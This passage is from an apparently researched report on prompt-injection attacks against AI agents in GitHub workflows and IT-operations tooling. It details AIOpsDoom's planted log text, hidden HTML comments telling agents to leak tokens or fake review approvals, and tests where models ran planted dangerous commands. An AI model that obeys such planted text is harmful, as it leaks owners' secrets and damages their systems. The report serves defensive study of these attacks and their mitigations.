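Some tasks need more than one repository. A bug in a public app may come from a server whose code is private, and an agent that can read both has a better chance of finding the cause. Organisations also tend to divide their code among many repositories for convenience. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra argues that a private repository was only ever an organisational boundary, which held as long as every reader was a human employee. Teams relied on employees with access to both repositories to know, without a written rule, not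 to paste private code into a public discussion.

Teams also needed an additional token for reasons that have little to do with reading private code. According to GitHub's February guide, they needed one to update a project board, to assign an issue to an agent, or to use a faster-starting version of the reading tools. The instructions for the general-purpose token offered a choice between selected repositories and "All repositories". The second option is quicker to set up and keeps working when the organisation adds a repository.

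The fixed search order can then spread this access to other workflows. Suppose a team adds the general-purpose token to a repository so that one workflow can file issues in a private planning repository. Another workflow in the first repository answers questions from the public. If that workflow has no token of its own, its reading tools will use the general-purpose one, so the public-facing agent may be able to read private code without anyone having decided that it should.

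Until June 2026, teams also had to create a personal access token to run Copilot in these workflows. Older set-ups could use the general-purpose token for this, which also made it available to the reading tools. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced on 11 June that the token created for each run would be enough. This removes one reason to store a broad token, but it doesn't remove tokens that teams have already stored or help teams that need to read several repositories.

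For those teams, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, whose tokens expire at the end of the run. Expiry wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the agent read the private file during the run. The tokens' default scope is more useful here, since they cover only the current repository unless a maintainer lists others.

### The same leak a year earlier

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack on GitHub's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and GitHub's server provides tools for reading repositories and opening pull requests. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to look at the issues in a public repository. One issue contained an attacker's instructions, and in response the agent opened a public pull request that revealed the names of the user's private repositories.

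Willison had worried that people would create the lethal trifecta by combining several MCP servers, but GitHub's server provided all three parts by itself. BeyondMachines (2025) advised developers to restrict an assistant to the repositories it needed and never to give it access to every repository.

Agentic Workflows uses the same MCP server. By 2026 GitHub had added a container, a firewall and a separate step for writing, but a broad token still let the agent read private repositories, and it could still publish what it found by posting a comment. An event on GitHub started the GitLost run, whereas in the earlier demonstration a person had asked for the work and might have been watching.

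### When the attack is an ordinary request

The attack that Microsoft observed on the documentation project was also disguised as a request for work, but it relied on step-by-step commands and a block of hostile markup. GitHub's protections might have worked better against this attack than against GitLost, because they would have altered the HTML tags before the agent read the issue, and the second agent would have checked the proposed change for malicious code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, recommends the design of Agentic Workflows as a defence against the theft of secrets.

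The GitLost attack used only visible text, with no code or commands. The question about the private README was in a numbered list, although several news reports describe the instructions as hidden. Levi calls the attack a textbook prompt injection, and an attacker's text certainly did steer the agent. But the agent was still doing its assigned task, which was to respond to the issue, and the question was part of the issue.

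This makes a common defence much less useful. Microsoft advises maintainers to tell an agent that everything in an issue is data and never an instruction, and to name the one job the agent should do. A triage agent can follow this advice, because it can label a bug report without doing anything the report asks. A task agent gets its job from the issue, so it would have nothing to do if it followed the advice strictly. A commenter quoted by InfoQ likewise argues that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work here because the user's text is meant to be an instruction.

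A filter that looks for suspicious wording has a similar problem. If the file is private, "What does the README say?" is a reasonable question from a colleague but a harmful one from a stranger. To tell them apart, the system has to know who is asking and whether that person may see the answer. The claim to be a sales executive couldn't prove either, since anyone can type a job title into an issue.

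Conventional software handles this by checking the user's permissions. The rule of thumb that David C passed on would do the same by lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text. The rule is impractical for triage but suits this task better, because an agent answering a stranger's question needs little more than the stranger's own ability to read public repositories and comment on issues. In GitLost, the rule would have blocked the private file but still let the agent answer the rest. It would also satisfy the Agents Rule of Two, because the agent would no longer have access to anything sensitive.

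The rule is harder to apply when a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to the agent. By assigning it, the maintainer approves the work, and the agent may need the maintainer's access to do it. A maintainer who assigned Noma's issue would probably have meant to approve a new colour for the login page. GitHub's record would show only that they had assigned the issue, not which items in it they had agreed to.

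## Incident agents misled by planted log entries: the AIOpsDoom experiments

The agents in the earlier cases read text that someone had written for a project, such as an issue or a pull request. An incident agent mostly reads telemetry. Although a company's own software produces telemetry, it often includes text copied from what users send, so a visitor to a website can leave text for the agent that later investigates a fault there.

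In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (August 2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues turned this into an automated attack called AIOpsDoom. "AIOps" is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations. In their tests, incident agents adopted the attacker's harmful repair 90% of the time. A revised version of the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### From an alert to a fix

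An incident agent usually starts when monitoring software raises an alert, for example because a website has returned too many errors within a minute. Some agents start from a support ticket or a chat message, and others run on a schedule.

The agent then queries the telemetry in several rounds, choosing each query based on earlier results. Logs record single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use, and traces follow one request through the services that handle it. Many agents can also run shell commands to inspect the system.

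Finally, the agent submits a diagnosis and a remedy, and an engineer or an agent applies the remedy. In CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Dario Pasquini says such agents can have administrator privileges, which let them install software and reroute network traffic. An attacker who controls the diagnosis may therefore gain much more than one who fools an ordinary AI assistant.

### How a stranger's words get into the records

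Logs record details of errors so that engineers can diagnose them. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server typically logs the requested address, and it may also log the name of the visitor's browser and the page they came from. A failed login often leaves the username in the log. The visitor supplies all of these values and can replace most of them with any text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

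The attacker doesn't need to know which values a company records. AIOpsDoom first explores a site to find the pages and forms that accept input. It then sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change, and requests pages that don't exist. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. A burst of such requests can also set off the alert that starts the agent.

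Attackers have long used logs to hide their tracks, for instance by inserting line breaks that create false entries. Developers prevent this by enforcing a strict log format. That doesn't stop AIOpsDoom, because its text stays within the correct field, where a conventional program treats it as an unusual username.

### A false diagnosis with a harmful remedy

The researchers also tried ordinary prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. They tried ten standard wordings, three times each, against the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these runs and ignored it in most of the others.

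The researchers succeeded with a technique they call adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking happens when an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its measure of success without doing the job. Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. In the adversarial version, an attacker supplies the shortcut. An incident agent has to explain errors and suggest a fix, so the attacker plants text that offers a plausible cause for those errors and a remedy that seems to follow from it.

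A well-trained model has reason to refuse a bare command to abandon its task, but a false diagnosis looks like help with that task. The name may overstate what the experiments show, because the agents weren't earning any reward during the tests and may have mistaken the text for good evidence.

In one run, the planted text attributed the errors to a web server that was too old for the site's encryption settings. It recommended adding a new source of software packages, which the attacker would control, and upgrading the server from there. The agent checked several metrics, then opened the web server's log and found an error about a nonexistent user whose "name" was the planted text. Usernames don't normally contain repair advice, but the agent adopted the advice as its diagnosis.

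It also looked up the server's exact version and added it to the report. This made the false diagnosis more convincing, because an engineer who checked that detail would find it correct.

### The 180 trials

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark with three realistic applications: a social network, an online astronomy shop and a hotel-booking site. They tested two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises the workflow and learns from past failures. Each ran on GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version).

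The attacker tried to get the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade a program to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers tested 36 combinations five times each. An attack counted as successful if the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to judge whether the two matched, and found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

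| What varied | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| | Astronomy shop | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| | Hotel booking | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Agent design | ReAct | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| | Flash | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Model | GPT-4o | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| | GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| Remedy | Downgrade a program | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| | Add a software source | 53 of 60 (88%) |
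| | Weaken a setting | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| All trials | | 162 of 180 (90%) |

*Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a summary by Koetzle and Pasquini for the security company RSAC, gives the average attack success rate as 89.2%. The detailed results show 18 failures, which makes the rate exactly 90%. A chart in the conference version shows 20 failures, which would make it 88.9%, so neither count explains the summary's figure, but the difference is too small to matter. The summary's 82% for Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to attack, is correct (37 of 45).

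The hotel site was harder to attack because outsiders could plant text only in the web addresses recorded in traces. Web addresses can't contain spaces, so the software replaced spaces and other characters with codes that garbled the message. The astronomy shop produced more telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, which made the agent less likely to come across the planted text.

Attackers don't need a particular kind of alert. Flash with GPT-4.1 adopted the false remedy in all ten trials where failed logins raised the alert, and in 11 of 15 trials where it checked the system without an alert.

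None of the applications had a real fault, so the attacker's traffic was the main thing wrong with them. The results therefore apply best to incidents that an attacker creates. During a genuine outage, the agents would also see evidence of the real cause, and the planted explanation might be less persuasive. The figures also count remedies that the agents only proposed. Pasquini and colleagues designed these remedies to look normal to engineers, but did not test whether engineers would approve them.

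### Why the filters missed it

The team also ran the telemetry through three prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel, an academic method, caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

Koetzle and Pasquini write that the attacks "worked" against the first two filters 100% of the time. This figure is the share of planted texts that the filters missed. The share that misled an agent could be lower, because an agent can still reject text that a filter lets through.

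Pasquini and colleagues suggest two reasons for the misses. The filters look for text that tells the agent to do a different job, which the planted text doesn't do, and they were trained mainly on ordinary prose instead of logs. A later study, Shah's *LogJack* (2026), supports the second explanation. Shah placed 32 attack texts in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's Model Armor caught none, though both recognised the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so it couldn't have caught them in the logs.

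Checking each field separately, without the surrounding timestamps and error codes, might therefore help, though attackers could still get past the check by rewording the planted text. Google told Shah that its reward programme does not cover ways around its safety filters, however serious.

### Removing the stranger's words

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads the telemetry, AIOpsShield removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to recognise attacks.

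1. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends requests to the application with a unique marker in every field that outsiders can fill.
2. It searches the telemetry for the marker, to find out which parts of which entries outsiders can control.
3. A language model writes a pattern for each type of loosely structured entry, so that a conventional program can pick out those parts. For strictly structured data, the program derives the pattern itself.
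4. When the agent later requests telemetry, the program replaces each outside value with a neutral label, such as "User#12".

The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can read the original text, because AIOpsShield changes only the agent's copy.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. AIOpsShield did much better than the filters, and its protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text.

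AIOpsShield appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. When there was no attack, Flash with GPT-4.1 completed 18 of 36 benchmark runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But those runs covered only two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user. Neither depends on what visitors type, so the benchmark doesn't measure how AIOpsShield affects the diagnosis of faults that do. For example, if a strange character in a customer's name were crashing the payment service, AIOpsShield could hide the detail the agent needed.

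AIOpsShield can also fail if it misses a field during set-up or if an entry has too little structure for a pattern. The researchers recommend checking the patterns by hand. Teams would presumably have to repeat the set-up when they changed their software, since a new release can log new things. Defenders have an advantage because they can read the application's code, which attackers usually can't.

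Outsiders' text can reach an incident agent through channels other than telemetry, such as support tickets. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026), which summarises a survey of operations agents, describes attacks on the repair guides and incident histories that agents consult. An attacker who alters these can bias later diagnoses. An attacker can also add documents that make the agent refuse to continue, which would stall the response to an outage.

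### Tests on models from 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were already old when the conference version appeared. On 9 and 10 April 2026, Shah tested eight models, including several newer ones. Each model had tools for reading cloud records and running commands, but the test program intercepted the commands before they could take effect. Shah ran each of the 32 attacks five times per model, and ten sets of harmless records for comparison.

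| Model | Tried to run the planted command | Tried to run any dangerous command | Tried to run a dangerous command after reading harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
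| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column counts only exact copies of the attacker's command, so it understates the attacker's influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the command, but it tried other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the attacks and in none of the harmless cases. The planted text probably led it to take riskier actions, even though it often identified the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a live setting.

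Wording mattered here too. GPT-4o rejected a command labelled as a system override in all five trials, but followed another that cited an invented company procedure by number in all five.

Telling the agents to investigate and report without applying fixes reduced how often they tried the planted command to below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which still tried it 30% of the time. This precaution is easy to apply, but it suits only teams that don't want automatic repairs.

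Shah wrote the attack texts directly into the test records, whereas Pasquini and colleagues had to get theirs in through a working application. An outsider would find it hard to write to some of Shah's records, such as internal incident reports. Shah's rates therefore measure how the models respond to planted text, not how often a complete attack would succeed.

*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) reports a similar risk in software testing. An agent read the error message from a failed test, which included a note written by a customer. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 trials, but the restrictions around the agent held. The article is dated 30 November 2026, so the problem persists in newer software, at least for some open models.

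### Fake error reports and a firewall's log

An attacker can sometimes write a whole error report instead of a fragment of one. Sentry, a widely used service, collects error reports from websites and apps. Websites that use it include a public key so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone can copy the key to submit a fake one.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that used fake bug reports containing text that looked like Sentry's repair advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent followed the advice and ran the attacker's code on the developer's computer. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the code ran with the developer's privileges, and agents ran it even after being told to ignore such text.

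Tenet found 2,388 organisations vulnerable to the attack, and more than 100 agents acted on its reports in controlled tests. Pinggy puts the success rate at 85% and says the attack works on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Most of the failed attacks involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. The overall rate combines different set-ups, so it is of little use for judging which models are safest.

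Tenet argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether an error came from a real crash. This seems overstated, because a developer couldn't tell from the report alone either, and an agent with access to the code could check whether the reported error was possible. The agents in the successful attacks evidently didn't check well enough before running the code.

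Sentry added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration. According to Pinggy, Sentry called the underlying weakness "not technically defensible" at the point where it receives reports, because genuine errors can also contain code. AIOpsShield's method would be hard to apply here, because an outsider can write so much of the report that removing their words might leave little to investigate.

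In August 2026 Tenet showed that an attack blocked by a firewall can still reach an agent through the firewall's log. The attacker put instructions in a web request, which the company's firewall rejected and copied into its log (Churchill, 2026, *The firewall blocked the attack*). An operations agent read the log and changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic. One leading coding agent did this in nine of ten attempts. Pasquini and colleagues had predicted that their method would also work on agents that analyse security logs.

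*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a demonstration of a ransomware attack by Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents. The target was a mock coffee shop running on Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many machines. The attacker made one failed login attempt, with a fake health alert and repair plan in the username field. The shop's agent followed the plan and installed a program with access to the underlying machine. The attacker used this access to encrypt the shop's files, then kept undoing the agent's attempted repairs for 20 minutes.

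This shows what could happen, but it is weak evidence of how likely it is. Straiker built the shop and chose the agent's permissions. Arrucha says the agent found exactly what its prompt described and applied the remedy as instructed, so the prompt may have made the attack easier. He gives no success rate and doesn't name the model. No survey supports the claim that every organisation with such agents has the same weakness. The most useful lesson is that Kubernetes can be set to refuse programs that request this kind of access, whoever tries to install them, and the test system had no rule to do this.

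### What agents may do without approval

The danger depends heavily on what a product lets its agent do. Help Net Security reports that some operations agents only draft tickets or suggest changes, while others can change live systems, a capability vendors market as "self-healing infrastructure". Koetzle and Pasquini add that it is unclear from public documentation how many products have defences against prompt injection.

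In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a compromise in which a separate program checks each action before the agent takes it. The program might let the agent read live data automatically, require approval for changes and block anything destructive. Shah recommends nearly the same division. Even a read-only agent, which can't install an attacker's software, can give an engineer a false diagnosis.

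In Google's detailed published account of the safeguards in its own operations, Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work to agents that manage an entire incident. They say an agent can act without approval only in specific, limited situations, and only after its choices have matched those of human experts often enough. Google repeats these evaluations every night on recent incidents.

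AI Operator, Google's incident agent, must choose from a list of approved actions, such as redirecting traffic or adding capacity, and can't run its own scripts on live systems. It sends each request to a separate safety gateway, which simulates the action, checks that it relates to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way. If the risk seems too high, the gateway refers the decision to an engineer, even when the agent could normally proceed alone. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agents' actions or withdraw their autonomy across the company.

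These controls would probably stop some of AIOpsDoom's remedies. A list of approved actions is unlikely to include using a stranger's software source. Downgrades are harder to rule out, because returning to an earlier version is a normal response to a faulty release. The check for an open incident wouldn't help if the attacker had caused one, and a simulation designed to prevent outages might not detect a security flaw in the older version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues name prompt injection and data poisoning as challenges but report no tests with planted telemetry.

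Google also uses what outsiders write to detect incidents. Its Detectr system reads social media posts, support messages and forums for signs of an outage, then sends a report to the relevant team. It has caught problems that conventional monitoring missed. Google treats the number of complaints as a sign of severity and expects the effort of writing one to discourage noise. An attacker who can generate complaints with a language model needs much less effort.

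## How many workflows are exposed, and how often they are attacked

Single incidents and demonstrations show how an attack works, but not how many workflows are vulnerable to it or how many people are trying it. Two studies from May 2026 counted exploitable workflows on GitHub, and one found 496 while the other found 4,174. A third study, from November, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden attacks on agents and found 43.

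### Two ways for outside text to do harm

Wang and colleagues wrote TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files and traces where an outsider's text can go. It looks for two patterns, both of which appear in the workflow that labels new issues on OpenAI's Codex project.

In the prompt-to-agent pattern, outside text reaches an agent that has tools. The Codex workflow does this when it puts a new issue into the agent's prompt. In the prompt-to-script pattern, outside text influences a model's answer, and a conventional script then acts on that answer. For example, the Codex script applies the labels the agent chose. Of the 496 workflows the team judged exploitable, 419 contained the prompt-to-script pattern.

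A serious example of this pattern is a template that GitHub published for summarising new issues. The workflow sent each issue to a model, then inserted the model's summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. Quotation marks around the summary were supposed to keep it separate from the command, but if the summary itself contained a quotation mark, the shell could treat the words after it as a new command. An outsider who got the model to write such a summary could run commands on the runner, even though the model had no tools. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

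Google's example triage workflow had a milder flaw. The model returned a list of issue numbers and labels, and a script applied the labels without checking that the numbers belonged to the issues under triage. Someone could therefore write an issue that changed the labels on other people's issues. More than 100 workflows had copied this example or a close variant before Google fixed it.

### What TaintAWI found

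The team ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows that use AI-related actions, which are packaged steps that any workflow can include. TaintAWI found a risky path for outside text in 881 of them. In 362 of these, an effective guard blocked the path, for example by letting only people with write access start the agent. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the 13,392. In 429 of these, the risky text came from the title or body of an issue.

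They also examined 1,033 AI-related actions and found that only 21 let maintainers control who may start them. The count overstates the problem, because the team found no language model in 301 of the actions, and most workflows use one of a few popular actions. Claude Code Action, by far the most popular, has this control.

| Action | Control over who may start it | Workflows that use it | Exploitable workflows |
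|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 (0.2%) |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 (49%) |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 (3%) |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | No | 244 | 31 (13%) |
| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 (9%) |

Part of the difference probably comes from how people use these actions. AI Inference sends a single request to a model, which suits jobs like summarising every new issue, and any stranger can start those jobs. But the built-in control clearly matters, because maintainers rarely add their own guard. Of the 881 workflows with a risky path, 335 had an effective guard in the action and only 56 had one that maintainers had added to the workflow.

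Many of the exposed workflows may not matter much in practice. Of the 496 flaws, 343 were previously unreported. The team prioritized 187 of these, in repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither, so some of those workflows may never have worked.

TaintAWI also missed some real flaws. The researchers checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and 13 were genuine.

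### Why JAW's count is eight times higher

Fendley and colleagues used JAW, the program with which they had attacked Google's action, to search for hijackable workflows. JAW does more than read the workflow file:

1. It works out whether something an outsider posts can lead to the agent starting, and what the post must contain.
2. It runs a private copy of the workflow with fake secrets. By placing a marker in the outsider's text, it can see how that text appears in the model's prompt. It also tests which tools the agent can really use.
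3. It writes an attack, runs it and revises it until the agent does the intended harm, such as publishing a fake secret.

The researchers collected 112,568 GitHub workflows from 55,684 repositories that had changed at least once in the year to March 2026. The 4,174 hijackable ones make up 3.7% of the total, which coincidentally matches the share that Wang and colleagues found. The total includes workflows of every kind, such as ordinary tests and releases, and the paper doesn't report how many call an agent. The hijackable share must be higher among those that do, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

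Another difference between the two studies is that Wang and colleagues excluded a workflow if a guard kept outsiders from starting the agent, while Fendley and colleagues included attacks in which a maintainer starts it. For instance, a maintainer might ask an agent to look at an issue without noticing an instruction hidden there. An attacker might also post something harmless, wait for a maintainer to approve the work, and change the text before the agent reads it.

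A Claude workflow that responds only to maintainers could therefore be safe by one study's definition and hijackable by the other's. Such workflows are common, so the difference in definitions may explain much of the gap, but Fendley and colleagues don't say how many of their 4,174 workflows require a maintainer's help to hijack.

JAW looks for agents that can use tools, so it would probably have missed many of the workflows in TaintAWI's smaller count. Most of those only ask a model for text and leave the action to a script. The two lists may overlap very little, so the larger count is not a correction of the smaller one.

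Both samples are also probably out of date. According to GitHub's annual report, the share of new pull requests started by agents more than doubled between March and September 2026.

### Whether these attacks would work in practice

Some security researchers doubt that most reported vulnerabilities of this kind are real, arguing that the studies assume unusually permissive settings. To do harm, an attacker has to start the workflow, get text in front of the model and deceive it, and the model's credentials have to allow a harmful action. The critics say that most agent workflows don't start automatically for outsiders, and that almost no maintainers change that setting.

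The figures for Claude Code support this criticism. Its default setting keeps strangers out, and only 13 of the 5,212 workflows that use it were exploitable. But the criticism fails for AI Inference, which has no such setting to relax. About half of the workflows that use it were exposed as written. Wang and colleagues also checked each workflow for guards and excluded the 362 where a guard worked, so they did not simply assume permissive settings.

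The critics have a stronger case about what happens after the workflow starts. The researchers confirmed the 496 flaws by studying the files and didn't attack the workflows, so they didn't establish that a model would follow an attacker's instructions. They acknowledge that a missing secret, a failed run or a project's own policy could make some of the flaws hard to exploit. By the time of publication, the team had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws. This gives the findings some support, though a sensible maintainer might fix a risky workflow without checking whether anyone could exploit it.

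JAW provides better evidence on this point, because Fendley and colleagues ran the workflows and required each attack to succeed from beginning to end. They used private test repositories and set the secrets and permissions themselves, which was reasonable because attacking the original projects would have been unethical. But their tests therefore can't show whether a project still had a valid key or how much its token allowed. Some attacks also depend on a maintainer starting the agent at a suitable moment.

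The 496 workflows are therefore best understood as ones whose files contain nothing that would reliably stop an outsider from attempting an attack. In each of the 4,174 workflows, an attack succeeded under test conditions, sometimes with a maintainer's unwitting help.

The critics also point out, correctly, that GitHub's token for each run is much less dangerous than a personal access token, because it expires quickly and covers only one repository. But a workflow with a weak token can still lead to harm. Cline's triage token was weak, but the attacker probably still got from the triage workflow to the release credentials, by a route that GitHub has since closed.

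### Searching GitHub for hidden instructions

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines how often people attack agents on GitHub. The researchers, who work at the security company Radware, collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added about 48 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from GH Archive, going back to August 2025.

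They first searched one month of posts for phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary sentences that happened to match, and others were security reports that quoted an attack. The researchers therefore looked for text that an agent receives but a person can't see on GitHub. They searched issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which Guan had used against Copilot.

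Most hidden text is harmless. Many projects, for example, put invisible notes to contributors in the form for new issues. The researchers narrowed the posts down as follows:

| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, leaving out known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model, gpt-5.6-luna | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra | 13,141 |
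| Contain more than text from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at AI agents | 2,281 |

The template check was necessary because GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so hidden notes in the template seem to come from the person posting. Without the check, the researchers would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the posts the models had kept.

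The manual review mattered even more for counting attacks. The models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining 5,251 posts as attacks. The reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels and found another 11 attacks that the models had put in a different category. The models' count was more than twenty times the reviewers' total of 43.

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn somebody else's agent against its owner, regardless of who wrote it. A project may tell its own triage agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. The researchers exclude tests that owners run on their own agents and clearly marked tests that can't do harm. They include tests that send data to an outside collection service, since a thief could use the same service.

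By this definition, 43 of the 2,281 findings were attacks. In another 345, people restricted what agents could do or asked them to identify themselves, for instance by telling an agent not to fill in the part of a pull request meant for a human. In 374, people steered what an AI wrote, for example by asking Copilot to review in Japanese. The remaining 1,519 were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents.

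### What the attackers wanted

The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million posts. That average is of little use to a well-known project judging its own risk, because attackers chose their targets. Nineteen attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four on Google's Gemini CLI project.

In 24 cases the attacker addressed a specific agent that the project ran. The agent did triage in 17 of these cases, worked in build and test workflows in five, and reviewed code in two. In nine attacks, the text included the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's workflow files first.

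Nineteen attacks sought secrets. In July 2026, somebody filed a plausible bug report on Gemini CLI about keys with special characters. A hidden comment in the report told the agent that looks for duplicate issues to encode its repository token and save it under a name that resembled the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed or posted this value would have leaked the token. Two other attacks targeted the Codex labelling agent in early April, a month before Wang and colleagues published their analysis of its workflow.

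Another sixteen tried to use the agent for something else. Eleven of these came from one account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on a single day. The issue told any agent that took on the work to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and fork the project. Another attempt involved a Discord game bot that turns players' suggestions into issues for a coding agent. One player requested a new command and added hidden text telling the agent to award a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review.

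In the last eight attacks, the attackers tried to fake a review verdict. On Microsoft's Agent Framework project, an attacker hid a note saying that an issue had already passed review and telling the triage agent to approve it. The agent decided which issues to let through, so an attacker who fooled it would also have got past the check.

Some of these people may have been researchers or bug hunters, though a maintainer whose token has just leaked can't easily tell. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to confirm that an attack has run, and several of the targeted projects belong to companies that pay for vulnerability reports. Few of the accounts looked disposable. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted.

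The number of attacks showed no clear trend. In the four months for which the researchers had every new issue and pull request, they found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks. Eleven of the first 15 were copies of the same issue.

Attacks also remain readable for a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one targeted project had removed an attack. Others had closed the issue, but that doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues could still read it.

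### Replaying the attacks

The census doesn't show which attacks worked, so Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks to five models in an offline test published in November 2026. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted. It could try to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment, but the test program recorded each attempt without carrying it out.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-5.6-terra never did what the attacker wanted. The fifth model, gpt-5.6-luna, complied in eight of the 43 cases (19%), although in one it carried out only part of the request. These were four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

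It was the smallest and fastest model in the test, and seven of its eight failures happened when it acted as a triage agent. This is worrying because a triage agent runs on every new issue, and teams have good reason to choose a cheap model for it.

Some attacks failed because the model gave no answer, which happened in 22 of the 43 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and in 16 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Giving no answer blocks the attack but also leaves the issue without a label or the pull request without a review. Both models sometimes gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so the visible part of the post was apparently enough to stop them from answering.

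A score of zero in 43 is limited evidence of safety, because it rules out only success rates above roughly 7% with 95% confidence. If a model obeys attacks like these with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance that all 43 fail is (1 − *p*)⁴³, which equals 5% when *p* is about 6.7%. The limit should be a little higher, because eleven of the attacks were the same issue. Counting those as one leaves 33 different attacks and a limit of 8.7%.

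Even a 6.7% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep posting, since ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The attacker could also revise the text after each failure, as JAW does, whereas the replay used each attack as originally posted. But the test may overstate the risk, because a real workflow might have protections that the researchers' short prompts and imitation tools left out.

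When the researchers removed the HTML comments, none of the models carried out an attack, because this also removed the attacker's instructions. The result confirms that such a filter would have stopped these 43 attacks, all of which the researchers had found by looking for hidden text. It is no evidence that the filter would help against visible instructions. GitHub already removes HTML comments before Copilot's cloud agent reads a post, and an attacker who knows this can put the instructions in visible text.

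### Markers that outsiders could forge

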